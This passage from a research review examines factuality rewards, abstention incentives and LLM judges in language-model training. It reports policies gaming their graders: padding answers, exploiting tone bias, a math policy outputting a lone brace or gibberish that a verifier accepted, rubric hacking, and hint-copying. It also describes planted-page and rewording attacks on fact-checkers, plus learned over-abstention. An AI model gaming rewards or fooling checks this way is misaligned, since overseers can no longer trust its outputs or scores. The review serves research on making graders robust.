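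*Conflict-only VeriScore* scores an answer by the share of its claims that no retrieved passage contradicts. It no longer penalizes true claims for lack of confirmation, and if all the retrieved pages are irrelevant, every answer gets the same score. But the policy learned to write correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. As with any reward based on a percentage, adding uncontradicted statements reduces the share of contradicted ones.

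In *Rating-based RAR*, the same verifier still reads the whole answer once, but rates it from 0 to 10. The policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The rating instructions reserve 6 and 7 for mostly accurate answers with minor concerns and 8 to 10 for answers with no errors, so a more assured tone might raise the rating by two or three points without any change in the facts.

A coarse reward helps here because it ignores small differences between good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* calls a reward model "oversensitive" if it scores equally good answers differently, and argues that these differences are more than noise because a policy can learn to exploit them. GRPO makes this worse when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 8 and four score 9, it pushes them apart as hard as it would push apart four rejected answers and four accepted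 ones under a binary reward of 0 or 1. With a binary reward, eight accepted answers all get the same score, so differences in their style don't affect the reward.

Binary VeriScore is just as coarse, and it still failed. The team concludes that the reward must both judge the answer as a whole and have only two possible scores. That is a reasonable reading of the experiments, but neither feature explains the short answers. Binary RAR stops the model from raising its reward by padding answers and reduces how much it can gain through tone. It has no term for completeness or relevance, so only the KL penalty and the starting model's habits keep answers informative.

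### Paying for "I don't know"

An abstention is the shortest answer with no claim to contradict. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading favors guessing, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes hallucination partly to that incentive. Binary RAR reverses it. On short questions, it gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer.

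After training, the 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 55.2 percent of PopQA questions and 27.5 percent of GPQA questions, having rarely done so before. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent on PopQA and from 49.4 to 60.9 percent on GPQA.

Training reduced correct answers as well as wrong ones. The published percentages imply that correct answers fell from about 20 to 18 percent of all PopQA questions, while wrong ones fell from 71 to 27 percent. On GPQA, correct answers fell from about 49 to 44 percent and wrong ones from 50 to 28. The policy lost one correct answer for every 18 or so wrong ones on PopQA and one for every five on GPQA. When the team required an answer to every question, accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both sets, so the drop in correct answers did not come from lost knowledge.

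Even this small loss departs from the theory. At the exact optimum, no accepted answer becomes less probable than it was in the starting model, so abstention could replace only wrong answers. But the theorem applies to the training prompts, and the loss appeared on test questions from other sources. The model seems to have learned a general caution that sometimes leads it to abstain on questions it could answer correctly.

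The reward doesn't limit that habit, because a model that abstained on every question would earn full marks. Chen, Asai and colleagues again rely on the KL penalty to limit it. They argue that the model can earn a high reward with the least change from its starting point by keeping the answers it is confident about and abstaining on the rest.

*TruthRL* assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to an abstention and −1 to a wrong answer. A judge grades each answer by comparing it to a stored one. If the policy is right with probability *p*, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing beats abstaining only when *p* is above one half. More generally, if an abstention earns a reward of *a*, guessing is better when *p* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2.

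The researchers tested several values of a with Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the policy retrieved documents to answer from. They also tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which is equivalent to setting a to −1. The table gives the share of questions with each outcome.

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
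|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (*TruthRL*) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The policy abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, as the formula predicts. Compared with the two-valued reward, *TruthRL* halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by 3.7 points. When the policy had no documents, the two-valued reward raised Llama's wrong answers from 53.1 to 63.3 percent, averaged over four sets of questions. *TruthRL* lowered them to 20.5 percent, while correct answers fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 percent. A Qwen model lost more correct answers, which fell from 22.7 to 18.6 percent, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent.

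The researchers conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining works best, but their measure nearly guarantees that result. They score a model by its correct answers minus its wrong ones, with nothing for abstentions, which is the same as the *TruthRL* reward. If a user considers an abstention worth half a correct answer, the policy trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores higher, 51.6 points to 49.2. A hospital and a quiz website could reasonably value abstentions differently.

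In another version, the researchers sampled 256 answers to every question before training. If none was correct, they treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on it. This reduced hallucination when added to the two-valued reward, but slightly lowered the average score, from 25.6 to 23.2, when added to the three-valued one. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the policy changed during training.

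Binary RAR could not simply copy *TruthRL*'s lower reward for abstaining. *TruthRL* has a stored answer for every question, so its judge can mark any wrong answer as wrong. But Binary RAR's verifier accepts any answer the passages don't contradict. When the passages don't cover a subject, a lower reward for abstaining would therefore earn the policy more for inventing a birth year than for abstaining.

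## Missing, outdated and wrong references

A policy can earn full reward for an invented birth year if the retrieved pages don't include the real one. A stored reference answer may also omit acceptable alternatives, be out of date, or have been wrong from the start. In these cases, the grade depends on the scoring rule and on whether the grader gives the reference more weight than what it learned in training.

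### When the evidence does not mention a claim

A *support rule* credits a claim only if the evidence confirms it. Claim-counting rewards work this way, including FactGRPO, the version of Meta's reward that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines. A *contradiction rule*, such as Binary RAR's, withholds reward only if the evidence conflicts with the answer. Suppose a painter studied in Antwerp and never won a medal, and the retrieved pages discuss neither his studies nor any prizes. Under a support rule, an answer gets no credit for correctly saying that he studied in Antwerp. Under a contradiction rule, it doesn't lose its reward for falsely saying that he won a medal.

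| Claim that no page mentions | Support rule | Contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|
| True: "He studied in Antwerp" | Penalizes it (error) | Lets it pass (right) |
| False: "He won a gold medal" | Penalizes it (right) | Lets it pass (error) |

Each rule gets one of the two cases wrong because the pages are the same in both rows, so a grader that relies on them alone must treat both claims alike. If 70 percent of unmentioned claims are true, the support rule is wrong about 70 percent of them and the contradiction rule about 30 percent. If 30 percent are true, the figures are reversed. The choice of rule affects many claims, since the annotators who tested VeriScore found the search results inconclusive for 42 percent of claims. A developer could have people check a sample of unmentioned claims to see which rule makes fewer errors, but the answer may change during training as the policy's outputs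 change.

A contradiction rule also works only if the judge can distinguish claims the references contradict from claims they don't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, has a judge mark each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient. The judge's instructions include three worked examples and a rule that missing evidence never counts as refutation. The researchers warn that without this rule, a naive judge treats "not mentioned" as "refuted" and reports too many false claims. A loosely worded contradiction rule can therefore penalize claims merely for lacking support, as a support rule does.

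A similar problem is that claims are harder to support the more detail they contain. In the instructions that Chen, Asai and colleagues use to label individual claims, a claim counts as supported only if the search results support everything in it. "He studied in Antwerp from 1889" therefore fails if the pages confirm the city but not the year.

Sometimes evidence exists but the lookup cannot find it. KnowRL, another factuality reward, retrieves Wikipedia pages by title. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that ordinary questions don't come with a title, so KnowRL's factuality term has no reference to check answers against on free-form prompts.

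### When the reference leaves out correct answers

Question sets usually store a short list of accepted answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured how often grading against such lists gives the wrong result. Two language models answered questions from three public datasets, and people judged 141 of the answers as correct or incorrect. Exact matching against the lists rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42 percent, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer that contained a listed one, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

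An LLM judge can recognize a paraphrase of a reference answer, but it cannot learn from the references that a different answer is also correct. Feng and colleagues took 26 answers from EVOUNA, a public collection of graded answers, that the reference-based labels marked as wrong but their own annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave 0.645 to 0.780. The gain across all answers should be much smaller, because these 26 are cases where the references had already failed. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged true details because they were missing from a human-written summary.

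Feng and colleagues then built a grader, FactForm, that uses references and retrieved facts in a fixed order. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia queries from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note. The judge fills in a form with five fields, and a program converts the entries into a score:

- An answer that matches a reference scores 1, and the program ignores the note.
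- If the answer doesn't match, it scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
- If the answer differs from the references and the note is silent, the judge's own knowledge decides. The answer scores 0.75 if the judge thinks it correct, 0.5 if unsure and 0 if it thinks it wrong.

Less specific and partly correct answers get intermediate scores when the note is silent, and a false statement about the very thing asked cuts the score to a quarter. The final score is

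s = 0.9 · B + 0.1 · h

where B is the score from the form and h is the judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. Suppose the reference for where the painter worked lists only Antwerp, the policy answers "Brussels", and the note says that he worked in both cities. B is then 1, and if h is 0.9, the answer scores 0.99. A judge that saw only the list would probably reject it.

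For the main test, Feng and colleagues graded 998 new answers and had people label 400 of them. They report balanced error, which is the average of the mean score of wrong answers and the mean shortfall from 1 on correct answers. FactForm's balanced error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional graders. The improvement came from correct answers, where its average shortfall was 0.082, compared with 0.161 to 0.198 for the LLM judges that saw only references. FactForm was more lenient with wrong answers than the strictest of those judges, giving them an average score of 0.073 compared with 0.027. This difference could matter in training, where a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts.

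FactForm helps most when the references are poor. On answers labelled wrong in EVOUNA, its balanced error was 0.156, about half that of the reference-only judges. On answers labelled correct, the judge that gave right-or-wrong verdicts had a lower error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer. The test covered only short factual questions in English and used Wikipedia as the only source.

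Incomplete references can also push a policy toward abstaining. Under *TruthRL*'s rewards, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the guess has more than a 50 percent chance of being marked correct. If a grader rejected 42 percent of correct answers, as exact matching did here, an answer would need about an 86 percent chance of being correct to reach that threshold. The policy would then get more reward on average by abstaining on a question it could answer correctly 80 percent of the time.

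Feng and colleagues saw a related effect without training a policy. They used exact-match labels to choose how to adjust a model's stated confidence in its answers, and accepted an answer only if its adjusted confidence reached 0.8. With the adjustment, they accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than with the original confidence, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the harm was much smaller and may have been due to chance.

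### When a record is out of date

A reference that was correct when written can become outdated. In one EVOUNA case, a judge that saw only the outdated stored answers gave a correct response a score of 0, while FactForm's note supported the response. Evidence can also be too recent for the question. If someone asks who held an office in 2015, a page that names the current holder may contradict the right answer.

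In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice an outdated citation when the record that should reveal it is incomplete. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define Internet standards, whose publisher keeps an index of which document replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old document after it had been replaced. The judge saw the question, the answer, and both documents' titles, dates and abstracts. Shah and colleagues had removed sentences announcing the replacement from the abstracts, so the judge usually had to infer it.

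Most tests also included a line from a record stating whether the cited document was still in force. With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup in the record would have caught them all. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed those 24 old documents as current. They counted a citation as caught only if the judge's reason was that a newer document had replaced the cited one. The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

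| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it could still read both documents. In most of the misses, the judge raised no objection. In two of the 24 cases, the newer document's title labels the old one "Historic", and Gemini still missed both once the record listed the old documents as in force. The losses recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted another random half of the replacements, though 12 of the 24 cases were the same.

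The record misled the judges even when it stated nothing false. "No replacement recorded" accurately described the damaged record, but the judges still caught far fewer citations than without it. When the record was called an unverified note, or came with a warning that it might omit replacements, three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, although the improvement was not statistically significant for Claude, which had lost only eight. Gemma recovered few of its lost catches.

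These changes also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers that cited an older document which a newer one had updated but not replaced. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of these documents as replaced. The number fell to none with the record, but was 8 with the warning and 10 with the "unverified note" label. Gemini wrongly reported 6 from the texts alone, none with the record, 6 with the warning and 4 with the label. The record was right about all of these documents, so a judge that weighed it against the texts case by case had no reason to start flagging them again. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges went back to relying on the texts. Some of the alarms were defensible, since a few updates introduced new versions of a protocol that a reader might prefer.

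In a later, exploratory run, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record conflicted with the documents. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, and each of the other judges did so in at most three. Gemini could evidently detect many of the conflicts it had not mentioned before. A developer could use such reports to leave doubtful cases out of training instead of rewarding them.

The two rounds together covered only 36 different replacements, all from one collection in which a new document often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract. Shah and colleagues also deleted entries at random, but real records lack recent changes more often than old ones. Even so, a developer who tested these judges only with a correct record would have seen nearly perfect scores and missed the problem.

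### When the judge does not believe the reference

Judges may defer to a record about technical standards yet reject a reference about ordinary facts. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible swap used another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, while a random swap used Joyce John II, a name from another question who is not a footballer. The researchers then wrote one answer to match the original reference and one to match the swapped reference, and had judges grade both answers under each reference.

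The judges had to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference, even if the reference was false. With a swapped reference, a judge that always follows the reference scores 100 percent, one that always follows the real facts scores 0, and one that rejects every answer scores 50. The researchers tested 13 judges on four datasets. Accuracy dropped most on SciQ, a set of science questions, and these six judges show the range of drops there. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first with the original reference and then with the swapped one.

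| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the swapped reference. GPT-4o scored about 50 percent, which would make sense if it usually rejected both answers, one for being false and the other for disagreeing with the reference. In training, such a judge would score every answer to that question 0, so GRPO would get no training signal from it. Llama and Qwen2.5-72B scored well below 50 percent, so they must also have accepted many answers that contradicted the swapped reference.

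Several results suggest that the judge's own beliefs cause the problem. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference was a wrong answer that the judge had given. Drops were larger when the swap named a famous person, and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts, where judges probably have weaker beliefs.

The researchers conclude that the problem persists in more capable models. Larger models were no more faithful to the reference than smaller ones in the same family, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 14 points on SciQ's random swaps, while the ordinary version lost 49. Newer reasoning models may therefore have much less of this problem, although two examples aren't enough to establish that.

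Asking an ordinary model to reason did not have the same effect. On SciQ's random swaps, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points with the standard prompt and 66.2 when told to think step by step. A more forceful instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, and worked examples made no real difference. Step-by-step reasoning did help with plausible swaps, reducing the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points, or to 11.8 when GPT-4o reasoned through each case several times and took the consensus.

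Shah and colleagues' judges trusted a faulty record, while these judges distrusted a faulty reference. This may be because language models are more confident about school science than about which RFC is current. That explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in their prompts and in the kind of error they introduced.

### When overriding a reference helps

That experiment always counted ignoring the reference as an error, but a developer who wants true answers may sometimes prefer that the judge ignore it. Suppose a misprint changed the painter's stored birth year from 1871 to 1874. A judge that follows the reference rewards the false biography, while one that knows the correct year and overrides the reference rewards the true one. But if the stored year is right and the judge has confused the painter with his namesake, overriding the reference leads it to reward a false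 biography that it would otherwise have rejected.

Which of these happens more often depends on two error rates. Let r be the share of references that are wrong and j the share of such questions on which the judge's own belief is wrong, and assume the two kinds of error are independent. Then

reference wrong, judge right: r · (1 − j)

reference right, judge wrong: j · (1 − r)

If the judge's errors are independent of the reference's, letting the judge override the reference does more good than harm only when the reference is wrong more often than the judge. If 2 percent of references are wrong and the judge is wrong on 20 percent of questions, only the judge is right on 1.6 percent of questions and only the reference is right on 19.6 percent, so overriding would do harm about 12 times as often as good. If 10 percent of references are wrong and the judge is wrong on 2 percent of questions,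 the figures are 9.8 and 1.8 percent, and overriding helps about five times as often as it hurts. When the judge and the reference share the same mistake, perhaps because both got it from the same website, they agree and the judge has no reason to override the reference.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3.

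The errors may also be mostly correct answers marked wrong. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of the answers that EVOUNA labels wrong are factually correct, while only about 4 percent of those it labels correct are false. With lists like these, a grader should trust a match but look for further evidence before rejecting a mismatch, as FactForm does.

Judges seem to override wrong references least when the error is subtle. Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. They then measured judges' agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with a correct human-written reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with an edited one. A reference from an unrelated question did little harm, with a kappa of 0.50. The subtle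 errors mainly led judges to reject correct answers. Judges sometimes recognized that the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly, but when they accepted an answer despite a wrong reference, it was usually by mistake.

*Judging Against the Reference* found the same pattern. Its judges followed plausible swaps much more often than random ones. Real mistakes, such as misprints and outdated facts, usually look plausible. So for a developer who wants true answers, judges that follow bad references are probably a more common problem than judges that reject good ones, at least on questions where the judge does not already strongly favor one answer.

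### When the judge writes its own reference

If there is no stored answer, the judge can use its own answer as the reference, as in Zhou's answer-first procedure. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers from six models, mostly to difficult business and finance questions. In one task, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with different references.

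| Questions | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Those GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Those GPT-4o answered incorrectly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own answers improved its overall agreement with people, but the improvement came entirely from questions it could already answer. On questions it couldn't answer, its verdicts were close to chance. Agreement on those questions fell from 0.28 to 0.14, but the drop is within the margin of error, so its own answers may not have made things worse. An average over all questions hides this weakness, which is especially serious for a reward model because a policy of similar ability is likely to get the same questions wrong.

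A human-written reference nearly closed the gap. Krumdick and colleagues also claim that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge without them. This held when judges graded one answer at a time. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own. In the paired task, GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen, 0.64 to 0.56. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written references once people had confirmed that they were correct.

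*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with 11 judges and 21 tasks. Without a reference, a judge's success on a question depended only weakly on whether it could answer the question itself, but the link was much stronger when the judge used its own answer as the reference. A developer can therefore choose a judge by picking the model that answers best, but the quality of the verdicts also depends more on the judge's knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

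A simple model explains why a threshold exists. Suppose the judge accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own. Whenever the judge is wrong, it rejects every correct answer, so its false negative rate equals its error rate. A judge that gets 60 percent of questions wrong would reject about 60 percent of correct answers. Judges without a reference are too lenient. On MMLU-Pro, Lin and colleagues' judges overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. A self-written reference therefore makes a judge too strict instead of too lenient, which is worthwhile only if the judge is usually right.

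Such a judge can still accept a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake as the policy, which is more likely when the two are the same model or closely related. Both may have learned 1874 from the same page, and the judge then writes "1874" as its reference and accepts the false biography. Consistent with this, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models. The difference was particularly large when judges used their own references or none, and a human-written reference reduced the difference.

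### Planted and model-written pages

A grader that searches the web reads pages that anyone can publish. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) describes an attack on automated fact-checking systems that gather their own evidence. Many of these systems explain their verdicts, and the explanations reveal which pieces of evidence matter most. The attacker writes false pages that target that evidence, and the researchers report that this misleads the systems considerably more often than earlier attacks.

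*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) rewords the claim without changing the evidence. The new wording keeps the factual content but leads the system to retrieve less useful pages or misinterpret what it finds. This is closer to what could happen in training, because the policy chooses the wording of every claim. If some phrasings happen to lead the search to more favorable pages, they earn more reward and training makes them more common, even if nobody plans an attack.

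The grader's design determines how much the policy can influence the evidence. The answer's wording matters most for VeriScore, which uses the answer's claims as search queries. It matters less for Binary RAR, where the answer affects only which passages are chosen from pages stored in advance. FactForm searches with the question alone, so the answer can't affect the evidence. However, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a falsehood on a planted page would still pass into the grader's note.

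No one appears to have published a test in which false pages are planted in a grader's evidence during reward training, so the effect on a trained policy is unknown. Collecting the pages in advance should make an attack harder, because the attacker would have to plant false pages before the collection and could not adjust them in response to the grader's verdicts. But any false page that was collected would stay in the evidence for the whole run.

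Pages written by language models could cause similar errors without an attacker. Suppose a chatbot invents 1874 as the painter's birth year and several websites publish its text. A search then returns several pages with the same false year, all from a single source. These pages would confirm the false year under a support rule, and could make an answer with the true year score 0 under a contradiction rule. Older or more selective collections reduce this risk but leave out information. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that OpenReward searches, for example, predates today's chatbots but lacks everything that has changed since.

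## How training magnifies the grader's remaining errors

If the stored pages give the wrong birth year for a painter, the grader rewards that year every time the question comes up in training. A grader may also make scattered mistakes, misreading a passage once and reading it correctly the next time. Two graders with the same error rate can produce very different policies if one makes consistent errors and the other makes scattered ones.

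### Consistent and random errors

Suppose the policy starts out giving the true year, 1871, in 70 percent of its answers and a common error, 1874, in the other 30 percent. At the exact optimum given earlier for Binary RAR, the odds between two answers depend only on their starting odds and the difference in their average rewards:

odds of 1874 against 1871 = (0.3 / 0.7) · e^((reward for 1874 − reward for 1871) / β)

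If the source contains the error, the grader gives 1874 a reward of 1 and 1871 a reward of 0. With β at 0.5, the exponential factor is e², or about 7.4, and the trained policy gives 1874 in 76 percent of its answers. Now suppose the source is right, but the grader reverses 10 percent of its verdicts at random. The average reward is then 0.9 for 1871 and 0.1 for 1874. The correct answer still gets the higher reward, so the error falls to about 8 percent of answers.

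| Grader | Average reward for 1871 | Average reward for 1874 | Share of 1874 at β = 0.5 | Share of 1874 at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Errs at random on 10% of verdicts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Accepts both years | 1 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Follows a source that gives 1874 | 0 | 1 | 76% | over 99.9% |

A weaker KL penalty makes the grader's random errors matter less and its consistent errors matter more. The grader's overall error rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose two graders are each wrong 10 percent of the time, one at random and the other because it always follows its sources and one source in ten is wrong. At a β of 0.1, a policy trained with the random grader makes almost no errors. A policy trained with the other grader gives a wrong answer to nearly every question with a bad source, or about 10 percent of all questions. It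 started with 30 percent wrong, so its average accuracy still improves, but on questions with bad sources it now almost always makes a mistake it used to make only some of the time.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that fit this pattern. Random errors in up to 15 percent of verdicts did little harm to training. In arithmetic, however, consistent false positives made learning stall or collapse, and the damage depended on which errors the verifier made rather than how many.

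Retrieval tends to produce consistent errors, especially when the grader uses the same stored pages throughout training, as in Binary RAR. Live searches may return different pages each time, which would make some errors more random, but a false date copied across many websites would still turn up in most searches.

### Exploiting a verifier that has the right answer

A policy can also find consistent errors in how a grader compares answers with a correct reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied this in mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using verifiers that had the correct answer to every problem. They began with rule-based verifiers, programs that test whether two expressions are equivalent. More than 99 percent of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, often because the format was unfamiliar.

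To recover those answers, the researchers had a small language model recheck everything the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 57.3 on six sets of math problems when an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model did the rechecking, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone. Longer training did not close the gap, which is consistent with the rules continuing to reject the same kinds of correct answer.

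The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, 73 percent of those it accepted were correct, up from 68 percent, and it accepted 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for samples of the same policy's answers showed no such improvement and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to reply with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long runs of gibberish, and the verifier accepted these replies even though it had the correct reference answer.

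The policy did not exploit the rule-based verifier, the small model in its original form, or xVerify, a model trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. But in a separate test, the original small model accepted 22 percent of wrong answers that opened with a misleading phrase, compared with 35 percent for the fine-tuned version and 0.2 percent for xVerify. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover these flaws. A more capable policy might therefore exploit a grader that a weaker one did not.

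The result also explains why a verifier's accuracy before training can be misleading. Researchers measure that accuracy on the kinds of answers models normally write, which seldom include a lone brace. Verifiers that read retrieved passages should have the same problem, since training can lead the policy to write answers unlike any in the test. The tricks that fool them may be different, because checking a claim against a web page is a different task from comparing two mathematical expressions.

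### Weak and strong verifiers with the same checklist

Checklist grading is closer to retrieval because systems such as DR Tulu write their checklists from search results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical questions, each with its own checklist. They ran the training twice, changing only the verifier that marked the checklist items. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three leading models on 83 percent of items, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92 percent.

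On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. The scores that the weak verifier gave its policy rose almost to the end, so a developer who watched only the reward would have trained for too long.

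Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of items newly credited to the policy that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak verifier and stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. Part of the rise may have occurred because the policy had run out of genuine improvements to find, leaving mostly false ones, but the decline on HealthBench suggests that the policy was also getting worse.

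The verifiers made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, when they inferred something the answer never stated, and when the answer was merely on the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes, but the mix was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A verifier that reads web pages could easily make all three kinds. For example, it might accept "He studied in Antwerp from 1889" because a page mentions Antwerp.

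Better verification did not make the answers more accurate. When judging by the checklist, the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier to the starting model on 86 percent of prompts. When judging without a checklist, it preferred the starting model on 78 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the weight in the checklists rewarded including something, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A checklist written from search results could have the same imbalance even if the pages were reliable.

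These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel consisted of language models rather than doctors. But false credit again rose by about 25 points when the researchers trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies against the weak verifier.

### Does training inherit errors or amplify them?

When a grader accepts both 1871 and 1874 as answers, the policy that exactly optimizes the training objective keeps the starting model's odds between them. On this view, the policy *inherits* the starting model's mix of true and false accepted answers. The opposing view is that real training *amplifies* the false ones, increasing their share of accepted answers. Four studies from 2026 are relevant to this dispute, although none uses retrieved documents.

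Zhang's experiment on short Python programming tasks offers the best evidence for inheritance. One version of each model earned reward for passing a task's original tests, about three per task, and another for passing a different set of about 105. The original tests made consistent errors, accepting the same wrong programs every time. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss before running the experiment.

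The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but training on them barely reduced the main model's performance. After 400 steps, it scored 0.20 points below the version trained on the larger set on new tasks, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set stayed at about 15 percent throughout. The model also did not learn new mistakes from the weak tests. When Zhang applied the same tests to programs sampled from the untrained models, the characteristic wrong output for 9 of 11 recurring errors was at least as common among the accepted programs as among those written during training.

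The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the runs were short. A follow-up of 800 steps on two other model families also found no growth, but it would probably have missed a four-point rise in one of them. Only about half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

The variety of the errors may also have limited the harm. In the group with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no single wrong program for training to reinforce. A misprinted birth year is easier to reinforce because it is the same short answer every time.

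*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports severe amplification in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on a task that made the verifier's error easy to trigger. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

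The starting point matters here, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mix in which 30 percent of the examples were accepted errors and another 30 percent were correct. Their analysis follows from a simple relation:

share correct = share accepted × (1 − share of accepted answers that are wrong)

Reward can therefore rise while correctness falls if the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows fast enough. Moya and colleagues identify two causes. Errors that are already common among accepted answers have more influence on each update. Also, the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones may be even stronger in accepted errors. For example, if correct biographies sound more confident than rejected ones, and false but accepted biographies sound more confident still, an update toward confidence will favor the accepted false ones.

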